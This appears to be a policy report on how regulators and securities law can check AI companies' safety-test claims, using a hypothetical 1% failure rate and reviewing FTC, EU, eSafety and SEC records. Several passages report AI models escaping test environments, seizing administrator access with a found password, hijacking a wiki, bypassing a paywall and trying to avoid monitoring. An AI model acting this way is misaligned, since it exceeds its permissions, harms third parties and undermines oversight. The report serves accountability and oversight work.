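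By late November the Commission had asked further questions, according to Uuk's summary of a report by the news site Rapporteur. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. A total count could reveal incidents that neither company had announced. The question about effects in the EU seems to repeat one from October, so the Commission may have found the first answers incomplete.

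Even a count of incidents is open to interpretation. Anthropic could truthfully report three, because its models broke into the systems of three organizations, or six, because they did so in six test runs. The Commission would learn more by asking for a list of every run in which a model reached a system outside its test environment. The question about changed practices is likely to get an essay in reply unless the Commission also asks for the written procedures from before and after the change.

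Stanciuc reports that the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies in early December, more than three months after the first round. In the reported questions, the Commission did not ask for the result of any particular safety test, so even complete answers might not let it confirm a figure like the 1% in the sample claim.

### Ten questions about one percentage

A company told to "describe your safety testing" can reply with 40 truthful pages about its teams, methods and values without mentioning the 1,000 harmful requests. A regulator that wants to check the 1% figure should quote the published claim and ask how the company arrived at it.

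The request should define a "run" as any attempt to put a test request to the model, even if the company didn't finish or count it. It should also require the company to write "none" wherever it has nothing to report, because a false "none" is much easier to punish than a missing paragraph. With those rules, ten questions would cover the sample claim.

1. *Which exact version of the model did you test, with which system prompt and safeguards, and which versions have you offered to the public since?* The company should identify each version by a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files change. The answer would expose a test of a safer or older model than the one on sale.

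2. *What were the 1,000 requests, word for word, and which requests did you remove from the set before or after the test?* The list would show whether easy requests diluted the result. The removals could matter even more. Suppose the company began with 1,050 requests and later dropped 50 as ambiguous, including 15 that the model had answered harmfully. The original result was then 25 failures in 1,050, or 2.4%, which is over the limit.

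3. *What did the model produce in each run, in full and in the original file format?* With the raw outputs, the regulator can grade the answers again. It should ask for all of them. If 11 of the 990 supposed refusals were actually harmful, a random sample of 100 would miss all 11 about 31% of the time.

4. *What instructions did the graders follow, who or what graded each answer, and which grades changed later?* The company should provide every version of the instructions with its date. This would expose a rule that the graders relaxed after the first results came in, such as a decision to count partial recipes as refusals.

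5. *How many times did you run this test or a similar one on this model, including runs you stopped or discarded?* A company that repeats a test can publish its best result. If a model's true failure rate were 2.5%, a single test of 1,000 requests would still come in under 2% about 13% of the time. With five independent tests, the company would have roughly an even chance of getting at least one such result.

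6. *How hard did you try to make the model comply?* The company should give the number of attempts per request, the prompting methods, the tools, any extra training, and the staff time it spent. It should also provide the results of any stronger attack on the same model. The regulator might learn that the company's own experts got harmful answers to a fifth of the requests in the same week.

7. *Which outside systems could the model reach during the test, and how did you check?* The regulator should ask for network records as well as the design of the test environment. In Anthropic's case, the design would have shown a sealed environment, and only the records could have revealed the open connection.

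8. *When did you set the 2% limit, start and finish the test, learn the result, approve the release and publish the claim?* Each date needs a document from the time to support it. The dates could show that the company chose its limit after seeing the result, or approved the release before the test was finished.

9. *Who designed, ran, graded and approved the test, and who objected to it?* The company should give names and employers, and say which outside organizations hold copies of the results. This tells the regulator whom to interview and where to find records that the company does not control. The FTC's chatbot order contains a useful addition, a demand for all documents about concerns that employees or contractors raised.

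10. *What did you conclude from the result, and did any internal document reach a different conclusion?* Drafts of the published claim belong here. An early draft might say that the test "covered only simple requests", words that then disappeared before publication.

Most of the answers would be files, numbers, dates or names. Questions 6 and 10 leave the most room for prose, so the regulator should insist on the accompanying records for those two.

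### How an answer can go wrong

A company may read a definition so narrowly that it excludes the most important material. Even the FTC's careful order leaves room for this. It defines an "output" as something the chatbot communicates to a "user", and a user as a human in the United States who has visited the product through an app or a browser. In a large evaluation, software usually sends the requests straight to the model. Read literally, the definition would exclude the model's 1,000 answers in the sample claim, because no user received them. The FTC could still ask about the test itself, because the order defines an assessment as any measurement of possible harm. But a request for a sample of outputs might produce no test transcripts.

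A better definition would cover anything the model produces, whoever or whatever receives it. The regulator can also require the company to state how it interpreted each unclear term and what it left out as a result. The FTC's order provides for an early meeting with staff, which is a good time to settle these points.

A company can also bury the answer in documents, sometimes partly because the regulator's request was too broad. The FTC asked each chatbot maker for all complaints since January 2022 on a long list of subjects, in a form that did not identify the complainants. For a company with hundreds of millions of users, that could be an enormous file. The AI Office's small safety unit would also struggle with that much material even though, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*, most of its staff have technical backgrounds.

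The remedy is to ask first for a list of every evaluation and then for the complete records of a few that the regulator picks. The FTC also requires companies to restate each question with its answer, number every page and generally supply files in their original format. A regulator can go further and make the company cite the page or file that supports each statement. Language models can help staff search the material, though it would be unwise to use a company's own models to read its documents.

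AI companies replace their models so often that delaying an answer can be as effective as refusing to give one. A complete answer about a model withdrawn two months ago may be of little use. Staged deadlines reduce this problem. The regulator could ask for the model version, dates and names within 14 days, test records within 30 and explanations within 45. A company that needs more time should get an extension only for the items it cannot yet provide, and deliver the rest on schedule. The first letter should also tell the company to keep the tested version of the model and all its logs, since routine deletion could otherwise destroy the evidence during negotiations.

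Companies often object that the information is a trade secret. In the FTC's process, the company must usually answer anyway, but the objection affects what the agency may publish. In the chatbot order, the FTC also promises, with limited exceptions, to give a company ten days' notice before disclosing material the company has marked confidential. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU's implementing regulation on model evaluations contains rules on confidentiality and on access to the Commission's file. A company that faces a fine can ask to see the evidence against it, which may include a rival's secrets, so confidentiality in the file matters to other companies too. The regulator can send its experts to the company's offices to read the most dangerous material, such as harmful answers about biological weapons.

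Claims of legal privilege are harder to overcome. In the United States, a company can withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, and material prepared for a lawsuit. An AI company might therefore have its lawyers commission the investigation of an incident and then argue that the findings are privileged. That argument does not always succeed. After a data breach at the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. A federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report because the bank had not shown that it would not have commissioned a similar report without the lawsuit.

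The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that attorney-client privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. An engineer's email to a lawyer about the ten failures may be privileged, but the test logs are not. The FTC therefore requires a searchable log of everything a company withholds, with enough detail for staff to judge each claim. If only part of a document is privileged, the company must hand over the rest.

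EU law gives companies less protection for legal advice but more against incriminating themselves. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that in competition investigations, privilege does not cover communications with in-house lawyers. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court held that the Commission can demand facts and documents but cannot force a company to admit to a violation. Courts would probably apply similar rules to AI Act requests. The Commission should therefore avoid questions such as "Why did you fail to assess this risk?" and instead ask for every risk assessment the company made before the test.

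### What companies can reasonably object to

Broad requests take a lot of work to answer. Each chatbot maker had to provide monthly figures for every product, broken down by age group, and search years of messages for relevant documents. The FTC also asked for the name of every character available to users, including those that users had created. Character Technologies' users have made millions of characters, and it is hard to see how FTC staff would use a list of them all. The people best able to answer questions about safety tests are often those who run them, so a badly designed request can take time away from safety work. The FTC acknowledges the general problem in its order and encourages companies to propose narrower searches that would still give the agency what it needs.

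The objection is weaker against the ten questions. They concern one test, and a company that keeps good records should already have the requests, outputs, grades and dates. If it cannot find them, the regulator has a reason to doubt the published figure. Question 5 could still be expensive to answer if the company runs similar tests every day, so the regulator might first ask for a table of all the runs, then for complete records of only a few.

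The companies also have good reason to worry about leaks. If the 1,000 test requests became public, developers could train their models to refuse those requests, and the test would no longer show how the models handle others. Attackers could study the ten that worked. A regulator's promise of confidentiality does not stop hackers. In 2016, intruders broke into the SEC's filing system and stole companies' unpublished financial results, which traders then used to make money. A company can reasonably ask the regulator to store the requests and outputs on a machine without an internet connection, limit the number of people who can read them, and delete its copies when the case ends.

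## What companies have revealed so far

Two regulators have published detailed accounts of AI companies' answers to compulsory requests. The FTC's account covers business deals, and the Australian eSafety Commissioner's covers companion chatbots. Neither includes a measured test result like the 1% in the sample claim. In the same period, the public learned much more about tests and accidents from the companies' publications and journalists.

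### The FTC's report on AI partnerships

The FTC issued orders in January 2024 to find out how closely three cloud companies, which rent out computing power, had tied themselves to OpenAI and Anthropic. Its five questions, none of them about safety tests, covered the agreements and the reasons for them, each company's influence over its partner, studies prepared for senior managers, exclusivity and competition, and anything the companies had given other governments on these subjects. The companies were still supplying information in September 2024, long after the 45-day deadline, and FTC staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) the following January.

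The largest sums in it come from press reports and the companies' public statements, not from the compelled answers.

| Partnership | Investment in the AI developer | Developer's promised spending on the partner's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

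Before the companies were compelled to provide documents, Amazon and Google were already known to hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, and the press had reported a $92 billion cap on Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits. The internal documents confirmed that more than one partnership included revenue sharing. They also showed that some of the companies had considered the possibility that a cloud company might one day buy its partner outright.

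Cloud companies had some influence over the developers, which varied by partnership. Their executives could advise the developer in at least one partnership, and they received advance notice of important decisions in at least one. One developer effectively could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud. A safety regulator might care about such a term because it gives a second company a stake in the release date.

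Under the spending commitments, part of each investment returned to the investor as revenue, which staff called "circular spending". One cloud company had concluded that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran short of money.

The partners also shared a lot of technical information, and one cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue figures. One planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Engineers from one company worked inside its partner, and a recipient of the orders called them "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Staff came closest to discussing evaluations in one sentence, where they wrote that the cloud companies would get direct access to the developers' processes for testing and deploying models. If they did get it, Microsoft, Amazon or Google may hold information about tests that OpenAI or Anthropic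 ran.

Staff also checked a public statement against the internal documents. One cloud company had said publicly that separate teams handled its investment and the cloud contract. The documents suggested that several companies saw the two as linked, and one cloud company's list of reasons for its partnership began with the prospect of a large cloud commitment. But staff blacked out the name of the company that wrote the list, so readers can't tell whether it was the one that had made the public statement, or whether it had misled anyone. A regulator could check the 1% figure in the same way, by comparing it with what employees wrote to each other.

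To protect trade secrets, FTC staff combined or anonymized the companies' answers, so many of the findings refer to "at least one partnership" without naming it. They also redacted the size of discounts, the details of revenue sharing and much of the discussion of possible takeovers. In a blog post about the study, they quoted a cloud company that feared falling behind if it waited for its own models to mature, but replaced the name of the company's partner with "[REDACTED]".

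### The dispute over the report's conclusions

All five FTC commissioners voted to publish the report, but two objected to Section 5, in which staff listed possible effects on competition. Staff wrote that the partnerships could make it harder for other companies to get computing power and skilled engineers, make it expensive for developers to switch cloud companies, and give the cloud companies valuable inside information. As an example of the difficulty of switching, they cited OpenAI's move to Microsoft's cloud, which began in July 2019. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggested that the move was still under way 17 months later.

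Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called this speculation. He supported publication because the documents revealed things the public should know, but argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry. He advised readers to skip Section 5 or "read it with tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objection and also suggested studying whether contracts between such companies could restrict free speech. She mentioned commitments about developing AI that some of the companies had made to the Biden administration. These included testing models before release, but her concern was censorship.

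Staff had already conceded much of Ferguson's point, writing that analyzing the effect on competition was beyond the scope of the study and would need facts from companies that had not received orders. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC at the time, was less cautious, saying in the agency's announcement that the report shed light on how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs".

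Ferguson was right that the evidence could not show this had happened. Staff found, for example, that cloud companies gave AI partners much larger discounts than some they advertised, but staff had not asked what discounts other big customers negotiated privately. But his advice to skip the section goes too far, because the section contains evidence that had not been public. One cloud company complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce AI chips, and that the discounts encouraged hoarding.

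In the blog post, staff listed six subjects for future work, which included data advantages, cloud contracts and the cost of changing chips but not safety testing.

### Answers that remain in government files

The FTC asked about safety tests in its companion-chatbot study, but it had apparently published no findings by early December 2026. That was almost 15 months after it issued the orders on September 10, 2025, and more than 13 months after the answers were due. The FTC's social media study took nearly four years, so the wait doesn't show that the agency has dropped this one. The FTC's page for the orders is *6(b) Orders to File Special Report*.

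Even less is known about what companies reported under President Biden's 2023 order, which rightly asked for the results of red-team tests. The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun to require the reports, and the department later mentioned a pilot survey. It did not publish the results or say which companies had answered, and the Defense Production Act generally requires the government to keep such information confidential. The public therefore doesn't know whether the companies sent detailed results or only brief assurances.

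### What Australia's regulator published

eSafety's notices of October 16, 2025 went to the companies behind Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi, and covered July to September of that year. The answers became public on March 24, 2026, little more than five months later, according to MLex's *AI chatbots fail to protect children from online harm, Australian regulator says* (2026). Unlike the FTC's staff, eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* gives a name with almost every answer.

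| Company's answer | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff responsible for trust and safety | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirmed user reports of child sexual exploitation material | 1,527 | 8 | 47 | 2 |
| Confirmed user reports of self-harm material | 642 | 28 | No rule against it | 2 |
| Confirmed user reports of pornography | 3,164 | 504 | No rule against it | 0 |
| Share of models with no filter for self-harm in users' messages | 0% | 22% | 100% | 50% |
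| Models that the company red-teamed | All | All | Some | Some |
| Error rate of its safety tools | No figure | "High", "medium" or "low" | No figure | Unknown or no longer recorded |

The user reports are worldwide totals for the three months and are easy to misread. Character.AI has by far the most, but it also has many users, and it has rules that they can report each other for breaking. A company that forbids less will confirm fewer breaches, and Chub AI has no figure for pornography because its terms of service did not mention it.

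Of these findings, the answers about red-teaming come closest to an evaluation claim. Chai said it tested each model before release and regularly afterwards. Nomi said it held back models that failed checks for self-harm, while Chub AI changed nothing as a result of its tests. The companies reported testing, but the published findings do not include how many harmful requests the testers sent, how often the models complied or what counted as a failure. eSafety says it gave the companies a list of safety frameworks and testing techniques and asked which ones they had used, so a company could answer with a yes.

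eSafety also asked for a number. It wanted the error rate of each safety tool, which it defined as the percentage of the tool's predictions that were wrong. None of the four companies gave a percentage in the published answers. Character.AI said its methods did not translate into such a figure, although it measured its tools in other ways. Nomi had once known the error rates of some of its tools but had stopped recording them.

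eSafety did not run technical tests or do other research to check the answers. It also withheld some sensitive information and summarized the responses instead of printing them, which makes errors hard to resolve. In one passage, eSafety wrote that Nomi had no tool to catch self-harm material in the output of 17% of its models. In the description of a chart on the same subject, the figure is 83%. Only the original answer would settle which is right.

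eSafety also gives only percentages, not the number of models each company used, though readers can often work out the number from the percentages. Nomi's figures of 17%, 33%, 50% and 67% all fit a total of six models, and Chai's fit nine.

Some companies changed their products around the time of the inquiry. Chai ended free access in Australia, and Character.AI introduced age checks and stopped offering its chat service to Australians under 18. Chub AI had already blocked Australian users on October 1, before the formal notices went out. Until then, Australians who looked for some of its restricted characters saw a message suggesting that they use a VPN, a service that can hide a user's location.

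eSafety had published a smaller disclosure about a leading AI developer a year earlier. Google told it that, between April 2023 and February 2024, users had sent 258 reports of suspected terrorist or violent extremist material made with its Gemini model, and 86 of suspected child abuse material. These too were complaints from users and not test results.

### What came out without a legal demand

A leak probably revealed more than any regulator did about how Meta had decided what its chatbots could say to children. In August 2025, Reuters obtained an internal Meta document that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. Less than a month later, the FTC sent its orders to Meta and six other companies.

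That October, around the time its answers to the FTC were due, OpenAI voluntarily reported test results on one of the subjects of the FTC's study. It said that in a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, a new version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of cases, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote the standard and graded the results with its own automated system, so the figure has the weaknesses of any self-reported test. Even so, it is more specific than anything the FTC has published from the companies' sworn answers.

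Much more became public after the intrusions of summer 2026. Anthropic widened its search for similar cases from about 141,000 test records to about 481 million, according to a blog post by Goryachev. It found a fourth serious incident on a second pass through the 9.2 million records that the first pass had flagged, and announced it on September 9. A regulator that had demanded a count in August might have received an honest but incorrect answer of three.

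OpenAI was slower to disclose that its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. The company confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that by early October OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

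Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 26 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The models had, for example, escaped test environments, hijacked websites or tried to avoid monitoring. This was the largest number reported, and the sources expected it to grow.

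This figure is hard to use as evidence. It combines two companies, real-world events with internal tests, and successful attempts with failed ones. Some of the tests were designed to make models misbehave, and most of the incidents had caused no known harm. The sources also did not give the exact number of runs, so nobody can turn the total into a rate. The figure does not contradict Anthropic's count of four, because Anthropic counted only severe cases.

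According to Mills in the same article, Anthropic disclosed in a system card (a document about a model's tests and behavior) that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. But Anthropic had chosen tasks that the model could not solve without escaping, so the 1.5% is weak evidence of how often it would try during ordinary work.

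### Secrecy or weak questions

The partnerships report contains nothing about test results because the FTC did not ask what the tests found. If the FTC removed every redaction, readers would learn only company names, discounts and revenue shares, and perhaps a little about how the cloud companies followed their partners' testing.

Secrecy better explains why so little is known about the answers to most of the other requests. Some of the questions about tests and incidents were imperfect, but they must have produced some information, and almost none of it is public. Confidentiality rules are one reason. An agency that is still investigating also has reason to keep evidence from witnesses who might adjust their stories, and slow drafting may account for some of the delay in the chatbot study.

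The Australian answers suggest another cause. eSafety asked for a precise figure and was willing to publish a good deal, but some companies had no figure to give. Changing the secrecy rules or rewording the question would not have produced one. This is probably less of a problem for OpenAI and Anthropic, which run huge numbers of tests, than for Nomi, which had seven employees.

Voluntary disclosures and leaks have provided some information, but companies choose which results to publish, and leaked material tends to be the most alarming. So far no regulator appears to have published an AI company's test result after checking it. The FTC could do so without revealing trade secrets. A company that has advertised a 1% failure rate would struggle to argue that the rate is confidential. FTC staff could therefore state whether the company's records support the rate without releasing the 1,000 test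 requests used to measure it.

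## Using what companies must tell investors

The registration statement that a company files before selling shares to the American public is open to anyone, unlike most of what companies send to the FTC or the European Commission. If the statement is false, the company can owe investors money even if it made an honest mistake. But under securities law, the result of a safety test matters only if it could affect the value of the shares.

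### How the SEC asks questions

The main part of a registration statement is the prospectus, the document that buyers receive. SEC rules require it to cover the company's business, its important legal proceedings and the main risks of investing. No item on the form requires AI safety test results, but the company must add any material fact that readers need to avoid being misled by the rest.

The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. For events that may never happen, it told courts in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) to weigh the probability against the size of the effect. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first trades briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. At that valuation, a one-in-a-thousand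 chance of a disaster that wipes out the company is an expected loss of about $2 billion for shareholders, and a reasonable investor would want to know about that risk. But this calculation includes harm to everyone else only if it costs shareholders money, for example through lawsuits or lost customers.

Whether the failure rate in the sample claim was 1% or 2.1% would matter a great deal to investors if exceeding the 2% limit meant that the company had to hold back its main product for three months, but few would care otherwise.

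SEC staff review the registration statement and send the company written comments. The company replies in writing and usually amends the document. Staff often ask for the basis of a claim, so they could ask which model version produced the 1% and who graded the answers. Under the SEC's Rule 418, they can also request engineering or management reports from the previous 12 months on the company's products, which could include an evaluation report. The company can't complete the sale until the registration statement takes effect, so it has a strong reason to answer quickly. If staff suspect the document is false, the SEC can question people under oath and block the offering.

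However, SEC staff don't routinely repeat tests or inspect logs. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", and it is a crime to claim otherwise.

The SEC waits at least 20 business days after a review ends before publishing its comments and the company's replies. Companies can ask it to keep parts of their replies confidential. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, so its letters could appear from about mid-December.

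After the offering, a company must file annual and interim reports, and its chief executive and finance chief must certify them. It must also report certain events within days. A 2023 SEC rule gives listed companies four business days to report a cybersecurity incident once they decide it is material. The rule concerns incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data, so it may not cover a model that breaks into someone else's servers.

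### What Anthropic told investors about its tests

On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft to the SEC. It filed the public version on October 26 and amended it on November 2 and 10. A company must publish its confidential drafts along with the public filing, at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anyone can therefore see what the company added or removed between versions. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the risk section ran to about 94 pages, longer than in a confidential version Reuters had seen.

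In the October filing, Anthropic told investors that four of its models had broken out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. In one case, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task. It found a stored password and used it to take administrator control of another organization's system, where it changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight. It had since suspended some of the cybersecurity evaluations it runs before releasing a model.

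Almazora calls these failures previously undisclosed, but Anthropic had already published all four in July and September. Anthropic's September post, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), dates the fourth incident to January and explains that the company's first search missed a set of test records. Anthropic took on a legal risk by repeating this account in a prospectus, because buyers of the new shares can sue over errors in it, even honest ones. A private company's blog post does not carry that risk.

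The count of four also depends on which incidents Anthropic included. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The September post does not cover an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. The day before the October filing, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had got around a paywall and collected public voter counts for the state of Georgia without permission. Neither case makes the count false, but an investor would be wrong to read it as the total number of times Claude had accessed something it shouldn't have.

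Anthropic was blunter with investors about its safeguards than companies usually are in advertising. It wrote that they were incomplete and "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also said that its most capable models had already shown abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons.

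In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from a close reading of the filing that Anthropic intends to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and that it will slow its development of advanced models only if the whole industry does so. Eleven days before the filing, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had already begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

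The filing is also one of the few sources on what the FTC wants. Anthropic confirmed that the FTC had sent it a civil investigative demand that month for material on consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. Securities law can make a secret request public, because a company under investigation may have to tell its investors. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the inquiry among Anthropic's troubles with the federal government, alongside a court case over the Pentagon's labeling of the company as a supply chain risk.

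### How the warning about faster research changed

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company meets it if it sees or expects the pace of progress to double, with two years' worth of normal progress in one year, and if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares what Anthropic told investors about this threshold in the three versions of the filing.

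On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. In the same amendment, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. It also deleted its statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

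One day before that last amendment, Anthropic published a system card in which it judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the system card covers only Mythos 5.2, while the amendment rests on a forecast of Anthropic's overall progress. He found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom, so the public learned of an important safety judgment from an amendment to a share prospectus.

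Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The timing is also disputable, since METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that Anthropic crossed the threshold by July. According to Rijo, companies usually file a first amendment to answer the SEC's comments or to update their accounts, and Anthropic's first amendment updated its accounts. The letters may show whether SEC staff also asked about the threshold.

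### Telling facts from warnings

A regulator reading a prospectus should first pick out the statements that records could prove wrong. The table sorts some of Anthropic's.

| What Anthropic told investors | Kind of statement | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Four models reached real systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours | Fact | Test logs with different times or another case of the same kind |
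| It notified everyone affected | Fact | An affected organization that never heard from it |
| It delayed training its next base model for more than a month to improve security | Fact | Computing records that show training under way |
| It found no evidence that the models tried to evade oversight | Fact about its own search | An internal report of such evidence |
| It has met the threshold for faster research | Judgment based on forecasts | Internal forecasts that point the other way |
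| It will let outside evaluators work inside the company | Intention | Proof that it never meant to |
| The FTC inquiry could force it to change its models | Warning | Almost nothing |

Opinions are harder to challenge than statements of fact, but companies can still be liable for them. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a registration statement, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong. A company can be liable if it doesn't hold the opinion, or if it misleads investors by leaving out facts about the opinion's basis. For example, if a company writes "we believe our safeguards work" after its only test of them has failed, investors can sue over the omitted result.

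A warning can also mislead if the company describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2019, Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges over this. It had told investors that someone might misuse its users' data, although it knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data improperly. This probably explains why Anthropic wrote that safeguards "have been" circumvented, and why in November it revised its warning that it might notice acceleration too late, admitting that this had already happened. For a regulator, such changes are often the most informative part of a long list of risks, because they show which risks have already occurred.

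### OpenAI and SpaceX

*Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) repeats a June rumor that OpenAI had also filed for an offering or was about to. OpenAI appears not to have filed publicly by early December, so outsiders can't compare the two companies' accounts of the summer's incidents.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on May 20 and listed in June, before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed those incidents. As a listed company, it must now keep its investors informed. Parekh reports that the AI business drove the first profit SpaceX announced as a public company, in October. This weakens the argument that a bad safety test might not be material to a group that also sells rocket launches and satellite internet.

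Filings by a company's customers, suppliers and investors can also help check its answers, though they are more likely to help with a contract or an investment than a test result. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, counted 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between January 1 and July 17, 2026.

### If the 1% stood in a prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a false or misleading statement of material fact in a registration statement. They must trace their shares to that offering, but they don't have to prove that anyone lied. The company is liable even if it was careful. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. Anthropic had 22 such banks, according to Rijo. If they investigated properly, their files may contain the company's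 answers to hard questions about its tests, and an investigator could demand those files.

An outside evaluator can also become liable for the part of a prospectus that quotes its report as an expert opinion. The company must first get the evaluator's written consent, which a small nonprofit might well refuse to give.

Under section 11, investors can recover only losses below the offering price, even if they paid more on the market. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and they opened at $111.50, so they would have to fall by more than a quarter from their opening price before anyone could recover anything. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so a price 10% below the offering price could mean claims of up to about $8 billion. The company would not have to pay for any part of the fall that it could prove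 had other causes.

Rule 10b-5, an SEC rule under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, covers more statements but is harder to use. It bans deception in connection with any purchase or sale of securities, so it can apply to a blog post, an interview or a private company's pitch to investors. Whoever sues must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Investors must also prove that they relied on it and lost money as a result, but the SEC doesn't have to prove either. For false statements in the sale of shares, the SEC can also use section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which requires it to prove only carelessness.

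The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 shields many forecasts from private lawsuits if the company labels them as forecasts and adds meaningful warnings. Congress excluded initial public offerings, where investors have no history of public reports to help them judge a company's predictions. Anthropic's statements about future models in its prospectus therefore lack this protection, while similar statements in its next annual report could have it. A separate doctrine that courts had already developed narrows the difference, because it also allows specific warnings to defeat a claim over a forecast. Neither protection would cover the 1% figure, because it describes a completed test.

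| What happened | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Graders missed 11 harmful answers, so the true rate is 2.1%, and nobody noticed | Company liable if the error is material | Not liable, unless it was reckless |
| Executives knew about the 11 answers before the sale | Company liable if the error is material | Company and executives may be liable |
| The company left out an earlier result of 2.4% on a fuller set of requests | Liable if the omission makes the 1% materially misleading | Liable if it also meant to mislead or was reckless |
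| The company never mentioned the test | Liable only if the rules required disclosure or other statements mislead without it | Silence alone is not enough |
| The company predicted that its next model would stay below 2%, and it did not | Not liable merely because the forecast was wrong | Not liable if it believed the forecast |

Investors have already sued under section 11 over claims about AI. In 2025, a federal court in New York let a case go ahead against GigaCloud, an online marketplace for furniture and other bulky goods, over statements in its prospectus about using AI in its logistics. The dispute was about whether GigaCloud used AI as it had claimed, not about the safety of a model.

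### The SEC's cases over AI claims

The SEC brought its first cases over exaggerated AI claims in March 2024, against two small investment advisers. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data and machine learning to choose investments. It admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not done so, but kept making similar claims until 2023. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and claimed to offer AI-driven forecasts. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

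In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a formerly listed company that sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had told investors that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in for the vast majority of orders. It had also failed to disclose that another company's technology ran the first systems it installed. Presto paid no penalty, partly because of its poor finances. The SEC relied on section 17(a)(2), so it did not have to prove that Presto meant to deceive anyone.

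The Nate case is the closest to the sample claim because the disputed statement was a percentage. Nate promised that its app would complete online purchases automatically. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that the app succeeded without human help more than 90% of the time. Prosecutors said the true rate was effectively zero and that contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed the purchases by hand. Saniger had raised more than $42 million. In April 2025 the SEC sued him and the Justice Department charged him with fraud. Nate was private and had no prospectus, so section 11 did not apply.

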